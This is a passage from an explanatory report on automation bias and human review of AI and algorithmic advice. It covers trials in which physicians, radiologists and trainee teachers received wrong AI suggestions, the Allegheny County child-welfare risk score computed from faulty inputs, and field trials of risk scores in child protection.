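It can also show what user training should fix. Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, almost entirely because they were overconfident about their own information. They responded to the AI's information about as strongly as they should have. If the same is true in other settings, giving people feedback on their own accuracy could help more than praising the model. Successful training would raise V(x), so fewer cases would need to be automated.

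The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimate the results with the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol. The best policy would send a far smaller share of statements to people than with GPT-4o, though still a substantial one, and would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. Teaching people to use the AI could therefore add little accuracy on this task.

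That conclusion is harder to apply where people have private information or conditions change, for the same reasons as with learning to defer. Dina's score of 4%, for example, would count as confident, so the software would decide her case without a nurse looking at it.

People may also react to the division itself. If a tool gives no advice on difficult cases, users could come to place either more or less trust in the advice it does give. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) notes that few studies have examined how people respond to an AI that sometimes abstains, and that no earlier study measured whether people accepted the advice it did give.

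### Paid volunteers and short tasks

Most participants in these experiments were students or paid online volunteers, and they had little time to learn. After their lessons, Mozannar's participants judged 20 photographs in about two minutes. Behzad's whole experiment typically took 15 minutes. Few of the experiments checked whether people remembered anything weeks later. Raees and Papangelis point out that reliance may change as people keep using a system, and call for more research on this.

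Participants also had unusually good conditions for learning. In Behzad's experiment, they found out after every decision whether they were right, whereas a doctor may never learn what was wrong with a patient she sent home. One in five of the AI's predictions was wrong, so participants had much more practice with its errors than they would with a tool that fails once in 500 cases.

In most of the tasks, people had to accept or reject the AI's advice on a question with a known right answer. Raees and Papangelis note that this is typical of the field, and that researchers have paid more attention to overreliance than to underreliance. They also find little research on systems whose output people can change or contest, although a planner who adds 60 units to a forecast is changing a system's output.

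The lessons about weak spots also covered errors researchers already knew about. Mozannar's program needs past cases with known outcomes to find a region where the AI fails, so it cannot prepare anyone for a fault that has not yet appeared. Professionals may be more likely to notice a new fault because they can compare a prediction with what they know about their work. They also have more at stake than the participants, for whom each question was worth ten cents.

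## Randomised trials that gave professionals wrong advice

Professionals also follow wrong advice about their own work, even after training in how to use AI. In the summer of 2025, a team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included evaluating a language model's output. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as their usual references. Half of them had access to the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

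Three assessors scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each physician was in. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with partly wrong advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with partly wrong advice.

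Both groups had the same sound advice on three vignettes, so most of the difference presumably came from the other three, where it would average about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on physicians who read a wrong recommendation was probably even larger.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial had no untrained comparison group. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. So the trial can't show whether the course helped, only that it was not enough to protect physicians from the errors.

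Measuring the course's effect would require four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each receiving either sound or partly wrong advice. If wrong advice lowered scores by 24 points among untrained physicians and 14 among trained ones, the course would have reduced the loss by 10 points.

Some of the problem may have little to do with AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A course on the weaknesses of language models might not change how physicians take advice in general.

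### A traffic light for doubtful advice

The same group then tried attaching a warning to each recommendation, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 physicians with AI training six vignettes and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with planted errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on medical benchmarks and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light.

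Three language models each generated a confidence score for the recommendation, and the software averaged the scores to produce the rating. Under the planned rules in the trial's ClinicalTrials.Veeva registry entry, the light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT is usually right 85% of the time and the three scores are 60%, 70% and 80%, the average is 70% and the light is red.

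Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be small. The trial tested both cues together, but only the rating could show a physician which recommendations to doubt, because ChatGPT's average accuracy was the same for every vignette. Some of the gain may also have come from physicians making better use of the sound recommendations.

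The red lights showed physicians which cases to check again, but did not teach them how to recognise a doubtful recommendation without the lights. The trial did not test whether physicians did any better once the lights were removed. A hospital that can keep using the lights may not need its physicians to have that skill, provided that the ratings are good.

The ratings will be poor when the models share an error. The registry entry lists the planned raters as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 also produced the recommendations being rated. Even GPT-5.1 had a fair chance of flagging the errors in the trial, because the researchers had planted them, but it might well miss a mistake of its own. The other two could make the same mistake if all three were trained on the same outdated guideline.

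When three models each overlook 10% of wrong recommendations, all three will miss only one in 1,000 if their mistakes are independent, but one in ten if they overlook the same ones. Faulty inputs are an extreme case of this. If Dina's record shows a CRP of 0, all three models receive the same false evidence for approving a recommendation that ignores her infection.

### Experienced readers and contrary outcomes

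Professional experience may give some protection against wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, with suggestions from a simulated system they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table combines the study's results with details from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

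| Average experience with mammograms | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 13 months | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Nearly 11 years | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the AI's suggestions were right, but when they were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the beginners, though the most experienced group had only five members. The beginners typically rated the AI's accuracy at nine out of ten and their own skill at two. Given those beliefs, it was reasonable for them to defer to the AI, and their first ten cases had supported doing so.

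In the RSNA press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggests showing users the system's confidence, teaching them how it produces its results and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The experiment tested none of these measures.

Doctors can fail to correct an AI even when they see the outcome of every decision. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

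The patients' labels did not affect recovery in either experiment. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug was useless. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

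| Drug | Patient's label | Share given the drug | Average effectiveness rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' choices made the labels look right. They gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 17 of the 30 others. At the true recovery rates, about 19 of the first group and 14 of the second would recover. A physician who compared those totals would think the labels were accurate. To find the error, she had to compare only patients who had received the drug, of whom about 70% recovered in both groups.

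That explanation does not work for the second experiment, where about 21 of the 30 patients in each group would recover whatever the physician did. The "less sensitive" patients provided a good test of the drug, because a typical physician treated 11 of them and left 19 untreated. About 70% recovered whether or not they were treated, yet the average rating for these patients was 47 out of 100.

The disease was invented and the physicians knew nothing else about the patients, so they had no medical knowledge they could use to question the labels. They also didn't know whether anyone had tested the AI. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may have been sensible under those conditions, but argue that the recoveries should still have changed the effectiveness ratings. In the first experiment, physicians' attitudes to AI had no detectable effect on how they used the drug, so changing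 those attitudes might not have solved the problem.

### Judging before seeing advice

Employers can also change when people see the advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university, 218 of whom were in the main analysis. The trainees read 12 classroom scenarios and, for each, chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons. An answer counted as right only if both choices matched an expert panel's, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

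One scenario described a student who rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The panel answered that silence alone does not show a lack of engagement. The misleading advice was to treat the silence as disengagement and favour calling on students at random.

Yan randomly assigned the trainees to three groups. One group recorded an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and the third had no AI. Six of the 12 recommendations were good and six were misleading.

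| Result | Judged first | Saw advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied both parts of the misleading advice | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right answer, good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Judging before seeing the advice raised accuracy by 16 percentage points when the advice was misleading. When the advice was good, the order made no significant difference, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest loss from judging first.

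People who answer first can compare the advice with their own answer. The trainees who judged first did change their minds. With good advice, 19.5% of their answers went from wrong to right, and with misleading advice, 10.3% went from right to wrong. Judging first could have made them stubborn, as Berger's team found that people strongly favour their first answers. Stubbornness would have protected the trainees from bad advice but also stopped them from using good advice.

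The experiment does not show exactly why the order mattered, because trainees who saw the advice first also got a prompt to reread the scenario before their final answer, and the other AI group did not. Yan had not publicly registered the analysis plan in advance, but the result was similar when the analysis included the trainees Yan had excluded for rushing or failing an attention check.

Judging first is a way of working, and there is no clear evidence that it taught the trainees anything lasting. About two weeks later, 192 of them answered six new scenarios without AI. Those who had judged first got 47% right, those who had seen the advice first got 41%, and those who had never had AI advice got 45%. The differences were too small to be conclusive.

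Physicians gained no advantage from judging a case before seeing the AI's opinion in a trial that left its advice unaltered. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American clinicians a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw its opinion first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, but the difference was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. Those who answered first still benefited from the AI, improving from 75% to 82% after consulting it.

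In that trial, clinicians who judged first pasted their answers into the chatbot together with the case. Everett's team had instructed it to analyse the case independently before considering theirs, but in the transcripts it did not always appear to do so. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion could have the software produce one before giving it the clinician's answer.

### Why a comparison without AI matters

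Many studies of wrong advice compare it with right advice, which mixes two effects. Let R be people's accuracy with right advice, W their accuracy with wrong advice and N their accuracy with no advice. Then

R − W = (R − N) + (N − W)

The first bracket is the benefit of right advice, and the second is the harm of wrong advice. A study can separate them only if it measures N.

For the beginners in the mammography experiment, R − W was 79.7 − 19.8, or about 60 percentage points. If they would have rated 50% of the mammograms correctly without suggestions, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 30. If they would have rated 75% correctly, right suggestions raised it by only about 5 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 55. Dratsch's team acknowledged that it had not measured performance without AI. The calculation also assumes that the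 mammograms with wrong suggestions were as easy to rate as the others.

The missing figure also determines whether a tool is worth using. If a share e of its advice is wrong, its users' accuracy is (1 − e)R + eW. That is better than N only if

e < (R − N) / (R − W)

The published accuracy figures fit an unaided accuracy of either 50% or 75% for the beginners. At 50%, the AI would help them as long as fewer than about half of its suggestions were wrong. At 75%, it would help only if fewer than about 8% were wrong.

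The trial with 44 physicians also had no arm without AI. An earlier trial by Qazi's group, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, included one. Its 58 physicians, who according to LUMS had also taken 20 hours of training, scored 71.4% with GPT-4o and 42.6% with conventional resources alone. If the later vignettes were about as difficult, even physicians who received errors in half of their AI recommendations may have done much better than they would have without AI.

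That is only a hint, because unaided scores vary widely between trials. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial with 50 physicians, access to a language model did not significantly improve scores. Sánchez reports median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. Researchers therefore need to measure N with the same kind of participants and the same cases.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 study by Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham, in which ten mammogram readers examined 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. When the tool missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. When the tool wrongly flagged a healthy breast, their specificity (the share of healthy cases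 they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%.

The readers' specificity on those cases was 39% with the tool, but it had been even lower when they worked alone. Without that first reading, the result would have looked like harm from false alarms. The tool's suspicion scores may have reassured the readers. On one normal mammogram, it marked three areas with scores of only 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers had marked a suspicious area on that mammogram when working alone, but only two did with the tool. The study was small, and the readers always worked without AI first, so practice could also have affected the results.

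The table shows which of the studies with wrong advice measured performance without AI.

| Participants | Wrong advice | Comparison without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 44 physicians | 3 of 6 vignettes, in one group | None |
| 72 physicians | 3 of 6 vignettes, in both groups | None |
| 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 mammograms, after 10 with right advice | None |
| 223 physicians | Uninformative labels on all patients | None |
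| 218 trainee teachers | 6 of 12 scenarios, in both AI groups | Separate group |
| 10 mammogram readers | 28 of 60 mammograms | Same readers, six weeks earlier |

In Yan's trial, trainees who saw misleading advice before making their own judgement did worse than trainees without AI. Those who judged first, then saw the advice, did about as well as trainees without AI. Good advice helped in either order. Yan treats these comparisons as background, partly because the groups did not go through exactly the same steps.

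The patients shown to the 223 physicians differed only in their labels, so comparing the two types of patient isolates the labels' influence. But no group saw patients without labels, so the experiments cannot show how much the AI contributed to the belief that a useless drug worked. People often credit a treatment when most patients recover, even without an AI.

### Errors far more common than in practice

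These studies included far more errors than people would accept from most working tools. Sánchez makes this point about the mammography experiment, in which 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. If a wrong suggestion lowers accuracy by 30 points but only two suggestions in 100 are wrong, the average loss over all cases is 0.6 points.

That calculation assumes that an error does the same harm whether errors are common or rare. But people may become suspicious of a tool that is often wrong and stop checking one that rarely is. The trials could therefore overstate the total harm from a tool's errors while understating the harm from each one. None of them tested this by varying the error rate.

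Whether judging first is worthwhile also depends on how often the advice is wrong. In Yan's trial, judging first raised accuracy by 16.2 points with misleading advice and lowered it by 1.0 point with good advice. On those figures, it would improve average accuracy only if more than about 6% of the advice was wrong. Adjusting for differences between the groups brings the estimated loss with good advice nearer to four or five points, which would raise the threshold to about 20%. Both thresholds are very uncertain, and neither allows for some mistakes being worse than others. A hospital might accept slightly lower average accuracy to avoid a few disastrous diagnoses.

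Planted errors may also differ from natural ones in kind. Yan revised misleading recommendations that experts found too implausible, and Qazi's team chose clinically significant errors. A tool in real use would probably make some mistakes that are easier to notice than these and some that are harder. In both teams' trials, the errors were in the advice and the description of the patient or classroom was accurate, so a careful reader could check one against the other. That check does not help when the records are wrong, as Dina's were.

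## A child-welfare score computed from faulty inputs

For about two and a half years, child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used risk scores that software often calculated from wrong data. The errors were accidental, and the workers were making decisions about real families.

Teachers, doctors and members of the public call Allegheny County's hotline when they suspect child abuse or neglect. A call worker then decides whether to have the family investigated ("screen in") or to close the report ("screen out"). State law requires an investigation of some allegations, including physical and sexual abuse. Workers can choose whether to screen in others, such as neglect and parents' drug use (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, 2024).

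The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 to help with these choices. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the first version, which had two models fitted to reports from 2010 to 2014. One estimated the chance that the authorities would later remove the child from home, and the other the chance that someone would report the child again. The inputs covered everyone named in the report and included past contact with child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and mental-health services.

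The software converted each probability into a score from 1 to 20, with each score covering 5% of cases and 20 marking the riskiest. The worker saw one score, the highest from either model for any child in the report.

A removal score of 18 or more also produced a "mandatory screen-in" label. A worker could still recommend closing the report, but a supervisor had to approve. The label depended only on the removal score, so a child with a removal score of 12 and a re-report score of 19 would have a displayed score of 19 but no label.

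### Wrong zeros

The errors came from the live database queries that supplied the models' inputs, which returned 0 for some counts and yes-or-no items when the true value was something else. A family with six earlier reports and a father who had been in jail could therefore appear in the models' inputs as a family with no record, just as Dina looked like Carl.

The fault lasted until February 2019, and the call workers didn't know about it, according to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022). Researchers later recalculated the scores with corrected inputs. A later paper by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, gives the results for 10,946 reports from the tool's first 17 months.

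| Score the worker saw | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 5,836 | 53% |
| Correct | 2,458 | 22% |
| Too high | 2,652 | 24% |

Most errors were small, with only 10% of cases off by more than five points. Some differences had nothing to do with the fault. For example, the county might have identified a different adult as the alleged perpetrator between the call and the recalculation. But even a small error could remove the mandatory label. By the corrected scores, 2,849 reports should have had the label, but only 891 of them did. Another 41 reports had it by mistake.

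### What the workers did

De-Arteaga's team studied 11,802 reports from the same 17 months, excluding those in which workers had no choice. Workers investigated 66% of the reports labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those given that label by mistake.

The contrast was larger in the middle of the scale. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. The findings of the investigations seemed to justify these choices. If a social worker visits a family and finds that it needs help or supervision, the county opens a case, which it calls "accepted for service". In this score range, the county opened cases for more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

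Workers clearly did not follow the score blindly, because they would then have investigated both groups at the same rate. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) takes this as evidence that staff treat the tool as a helpful source of information without relying on it too much.

### Correcting the score or ignoring it

The gap between 60% and 30% would also appear if the workers had never looked at the score. A worker might ignore it and investigate every family with three or more earlier reports. False zeros tend to lower the scores of families with long records, whom she would investigate anyway. In the data, she would seem to be catching the model's errors even though she didn't know the score.

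Some evidence suggests that real workers did use the tool. Among reports whose corrected score qualified them for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards, with a sharp jump in the first month. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%, probably because the county had the resources for only a limited number.

However, the label can't explain much of that rise. It was missing from more than two-thirds of the reports that should have had it, and workers investigated those reports about as often as the labelled ones. Fogliato and colleagues point out that most of the reports missing the label still displayed fairly high scores. They also suggest that the tool may have led workers to look more closely at families' histories. If so, it improved their judgement even when its output was wrong.

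The 57% figure is weak evidence by itself. If it rests on about 41 reports, as in the later paper, its margin of error is roughly 15 percentage points, so the range easily includes 66%. The later paper even finds a hint of automation bias in this group. Workers seemed more likely to investigate these reports than similar ones without the label, and the investigations were less likely to lead to a case. The two papers also use different samples, and the overall share of reports investigated after the tool's introduction is about 45% in the first and 57% in the second.

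The errors were also not random, since Fogliato's team could partly predict their size from other facts about a case. Neither the team nor the county could reproduce the fault. Among reports with similar corrected scores, the team found that workers were more likely to investigate when the displayed score was too low than when it was right. A falsely low score is unlikely to cause more investigations, so these families were probably at greater risk than even the corrected score indicated. Consistent with this, the county opened cases for them more often.

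The corrected score is only what the model would have produced with the right inputs, and it can still be wrong about a family. A worker may be right to close a report with a corrected score of 19, for example if the child has since moved in with a grandmother and is safe there.

The county's decision on whether to open a case is a better test, because the investigators never see the score. But they can presumably read the same records as the call workers, and a long history might make them more likely to open a case. There is also no such outcome for families nobody visited, so we cannot tell from the figures how many children in danger the workers missed.

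Even allowing for these objections, workers had information about risk that the displayed score lacked, and they acted on it. They did this most clearly when the score was too low, which was also the most common error. This finding is narrower than the claim that humans catch the machine's mistakes.

### Why access may matter more than a course

The call workers could hear the caller's account and open ClientView, a system that displays the county's records on every child and adult in a report. Those records were correct even when the score was wrong. Calls took 25 to 35 minutes on average to handle, so workers had some time to read the records. If ClientView had relied on the same faulty queries, it would have shown no history either, and workers could have learned of it only from the caller, however much they had been taught about algorithms.

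The workers' training was modest. Before the launch, they attended a three-hour session on what risk modelling is, how developers had built the model and how well it predicted. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), which the county summarises, reports interviews with workers who did not know what data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some reran the tool with slightly different details to find out. So workers made up for errors in the tool's inputs without knowing what all those inputs were.

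The workers' access to the facts is therefore a more plausible explanation than their understanding of the model. De-Arteaga and colleagues call this access a key factor but could not test its effect, because every worker had it. By contrast, the 223 physicians misled by an AI's labels knew nothing else about their fictitious patients.

Access to information helps only people who can interpret it. Many of the workers had done the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga's team wondered whether newer staff would do as well. To investigate, Cheng and Chouldechova compared 11 senior workers, who had screened at least 300 reports both before and after the tool arrived, with 16 junior full-time workers who started later and 49 temporary or occasional workers.

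Junior workers followed the score slightly more closely than senior workers. With other recorded facts held equal, each extra point on the score raised the chance of an investigation by about 1.1 percentage points for juniors and 0.8 for seniors. But all three groups of workers responded similarly to scores that were too low. Among reports without the mandatory label, they investigated reports with these scores 14 or 15 percentage points more often than reports for which the same displayed score was correct.

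This is consistent with access mattering more than experience, since all three groups could open the same records. It doesn't prove this, because a worker who ignored the score would produce the same pattern. Cheng and Chouldechova also measured only what workers decided, not whether those decisions were right. Scores that were too high made little difference to decisions. Such errors may be harder to notice, or workers may prefer an unnecessary visit to leaving a child in danger.

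Call workers made good decisions about individual families without discovering the fault. The tool showed a score without its inputs, so nobody could see, for example, that it had counted zero earlier reports for a family whose records listed six. De-Arteaga's team thinks displaying the inputs might have revealed the problem, but might also have led workers to trust the summary and stop opening the records. A dashboard like the Mayo Clinic's would probably have shown a suspicious number of zeros without extra work for the call workers.

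### How caseworkers talk about a score

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) helps show how people can disagree with a score for years without reporting a fault. The study analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports. The county used a similar tool, which predicted from 460 inputs whether the authorities would remove a child from home within two years. The recordings came from a randomised trial in which only some teams could see the score, and those teams looked at it after discussing the report.

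When the score matched their own judgment, the caseworkers noted this and moved on. They mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker said of a score of 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The screen also showed the share of children removed from home at each score, which was under 5% for scores below 9 and 35% for a score of 20, but the caseworkers discussed only the score.

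When the score surprised them, they usually explained it away, attributing a low score to a lack of history, or a high one to old problems or a parent's drinking. This was often sensible, because the score did not factor in the new allegation. But the same habit could hide an input error, since a team that can always explain an odd score has little reason to check the data.

The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of the score. In both, the team had planned to close the report but reconsidered after seeing a high score (16 in one case, 20 in the other). Overall, the teams' decisions had no detectable relation to the score. One might expect some relation even if the teams had never seen the score, because in Allegheny County investigations were already more common at higher scores before the county began using the tool. But the study included so few reports that it could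 have missed a modest relation.

These caseworkers had also received three hours of mandatory training on the tool. The training covered which records the tool used, and parents' criminal records were not among them. Yet caseworkers predicted high scores for families because of criminal records, and some admitted they had not read the training materials. The training evidently did not give them reliable knowledge of the model's inputs, the kind of knowledge that helped people forecast demand in the laboratory.

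Douglas County's teams were still new to the tool and knew that researchers were recording them. They also worked in groups and formed a view before seeing the score, whereas each call worker in Allegheny County handled a report alone before passing it to a supervisor. The transcripts therefore suggest how the Allegheny workers might have reasoned but cannot confirm it.

### Miscalculated sentences in Maryland

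An older study from the courts examined errors made by people rather than software. Maryland's judges receive a recommended sentence, calculated by hand on a paper form, and are free to depart from it. In *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2011) studied the effect of calculation errors, which appeared in about ten percent of these recommendations. If an error in the recommendation changes the sentence, the recommendation itself must be influencing the judge. This is easier to interpret than the Allegheny data if the errors have little to do with how serious the crime was.

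For property crimes, the study found no sign that recommendations influenced sentences, perhaps because judges handle so many of these cases that they don't need the advice. Recommendations, whether right or wrong, had more influence for crimes that were rarer and more complicated to sentence. The study also found tentative evidence that parole boards later offset some of the remaining effect.

De-Arteaga's team adds that for violent crimes, judges tended to follow mistakenly lenient recommendations and discount mistakenly harsh ones. In Allegheny County, by contrast, mistakenly low scores had little influence on workers. Officials may resist the errors whose consequences they fear most. A judge may most fear giving an unjustly long sentence, and a call worker may most fear overlooking a child. If so, people checking a tool will be much better at stopping one kind of error than the other.

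Familiarity with the type of case seems to have protected the judges, but years of experience made no difference to how the call workers handled scores that were too low. These findings are compatible because a judge in a routine burglary case and a new call worker with a family's file open both have good grounds for a decision even without the recommendation. A judge facing an unusual crime has less to base a decision on.

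### The tool since the fault

The county began replacing the first version before the fault ended. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019) dates the second version to December 2018, and a third was in use by July 2019. Later versions predict only whether a child will be removed from home. The county stopped predicting new reports because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

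The display has also changed. As of 2024, if the score is 18 to 20 and the household has a child under 16, the worker sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software preselects an investigation. If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, the worker sees "low-risk protocol" and the software preselects closing the report. Supervisors regularly override these choices.

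In the same paper, the county said it planned to create a course for new staff on the science behind the tool and how the county uses it. It also planned to give call workers feedback on which kinds of override improve or weaken their decisions. Workers seldom learn what happened to the families they did not have investigated, a problem that remained after Kawakami's interviews. The feedback would address this, but it will be incomplete unless the county also tracks later reports and injuries among those families.

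The tool remains in use, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page. The page describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. The model predicts something narrower, removal from home, and a child can suffer harm without being removed.

A repeat of the old fault could do more damage under the new rules. Most of the errors made scores too low, and in the first version the worker could simply weigh a low score against the records. Now a family whose history is wrongly entered as zeros could score 12 or below, and the software would preselect closing the report. The worker would still have the information from the call and the records, but would need a supervisor to change the decision.

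## Field studies of whether human discretion improves outcomes

The Allegheny records show how call workers responded to wrong scores, but not whether the tool made children safer. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) measured that directly with a randomised trial in one of the largest counties in Colorado. Teams of about five child-protection workers there meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The teams could look up a risk score from 1 to 20 for a randomly chosen group of the reported households, but the screen showed no score for the rest.

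The trial covered 4,681 children and ran from November 2020 to March 2022. As in Allegheny County, the score predicted whether the authorities would remove a child from home within two years. It was based mostly on the family's past contact with child welfare and did not use the new allegation, which a team member read aloud before anyone looked up the score. Teams could disregard the score. They wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

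Grimon and Mills then checked hospital records from the whole state. Children in the control group averaged 0.166 admissions with an injury, and access to the score reduced this by 0.034, or 21%. If the score had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time (p = 0.068). An index that combined injuries with five other signs of possible maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six components in advance, but had not planned to combine them into an index. They detected no change in later reports or removals from home. This is reasonably good evidence that the score protected some children, though the size of the benefit is uncertain.

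### How the teams' choices changed

Teams with the score did not investigate more families. The share investigated stayed at about 30%, and children with high scores were no more likely to get a visit than before. In both groups, the chance of an investigation hardly depended on the score.

But the teams with scores chose different children. Among children whose reports were closed, those in the group with scores later had 0.06 standard deviations less harm on the hospital index. Random assignment had made the two groups similar at the start, and no investigator visited these families after the first report, so the most likely explanation is that teams with scores were better at recognising which children were safe. Investigators also found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited in the group with scores, compared with 6% in the control group. The investigators had not seen the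 scores, so they are unlikely to have looked harder because of them.

Notes from the meetings give some idea of how this happened. Teams with the score were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to use words such as "new" or "prior". The benefits were almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on how the new allegation fitted into it. They can't rule out that any number on the screen would have helped by reminding teams to think about the family's past.

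A high score is also not always a good reason for a visit. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had had an investigation in the previous year, so another might have added little. A child with no history and a violent new stepfather could have a low score but gain much more from a visit.

Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had followed the score and investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that children whom the teams had investigated but the algorithm would have passed over would have been just as safe without an investigation. Even so, for realistic benefits of an investigation, the estimated outcomes were no better than those of teams that had the score.

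They also looked at children who scored 20 but whose reports the teams closed. These children later had almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average when teams didn't have the tool, and about 0.1 more when they did. A rule requiring an investigation for every score of 20 might therefore have helped teams that couldn't see the score, but would have added little for teams that could.

### The trial in Northampton County

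Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report a trial of similar size, with 4,752 referrals over 14 months, in which supervisors decided which child-protection cases needed closer scrutiny. In this trial, decisions did follow the score more closely.

| | Colorado | Northampton County |
|---|---|---|
| Who saw the score | Teams deciding whether to investigate | Supervisors deciding which cases needed scrutiny |
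| Change for children with high scores | No more investigations | More foster-care placements and services |
| Main sign of benefit | Fewer hospital visits linked to harm | Fewer later reports of maltreatment |

Both trials found that a score can help, but with different decisions. In Colorado, the new allegation often determined whether a visit was necessary, regardless of the family's history. A ranking by risk may be more useful to a supervisor choosing which cases to examine more closely.

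Later reports of maltreatment are an imperfect measure of children's safety because they depend on somebody noticing a problem and calling. In Northampton County, reports may have fallen partly because children were moved into foster care, away from the families in question. That may have protected them, but separation also causes harm that a count of reports leaves out. Hospital records depend less on the agency's own decisions, and in Colorado they showed improvement even though later reports did not clearly fall.

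Neither trial found that the score widened racial disparities. In Colorado, teams with the score investigated far fewer of the Black children with low scores, but the whole sample included only 170 Black children.

### Two comparisons that can disagree

Both trials compared people who had a score with people who did not, which measures the value of the score. Testing whether it helps to let people override the score requires comparing their decisions with those the score alone would have produced.

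Suppose a court or agency makes 1,000 decisions in each of three ways.

| Who decides | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| People without the score | 200 |
| People with the score | 170 |
| The score alone | 150 |

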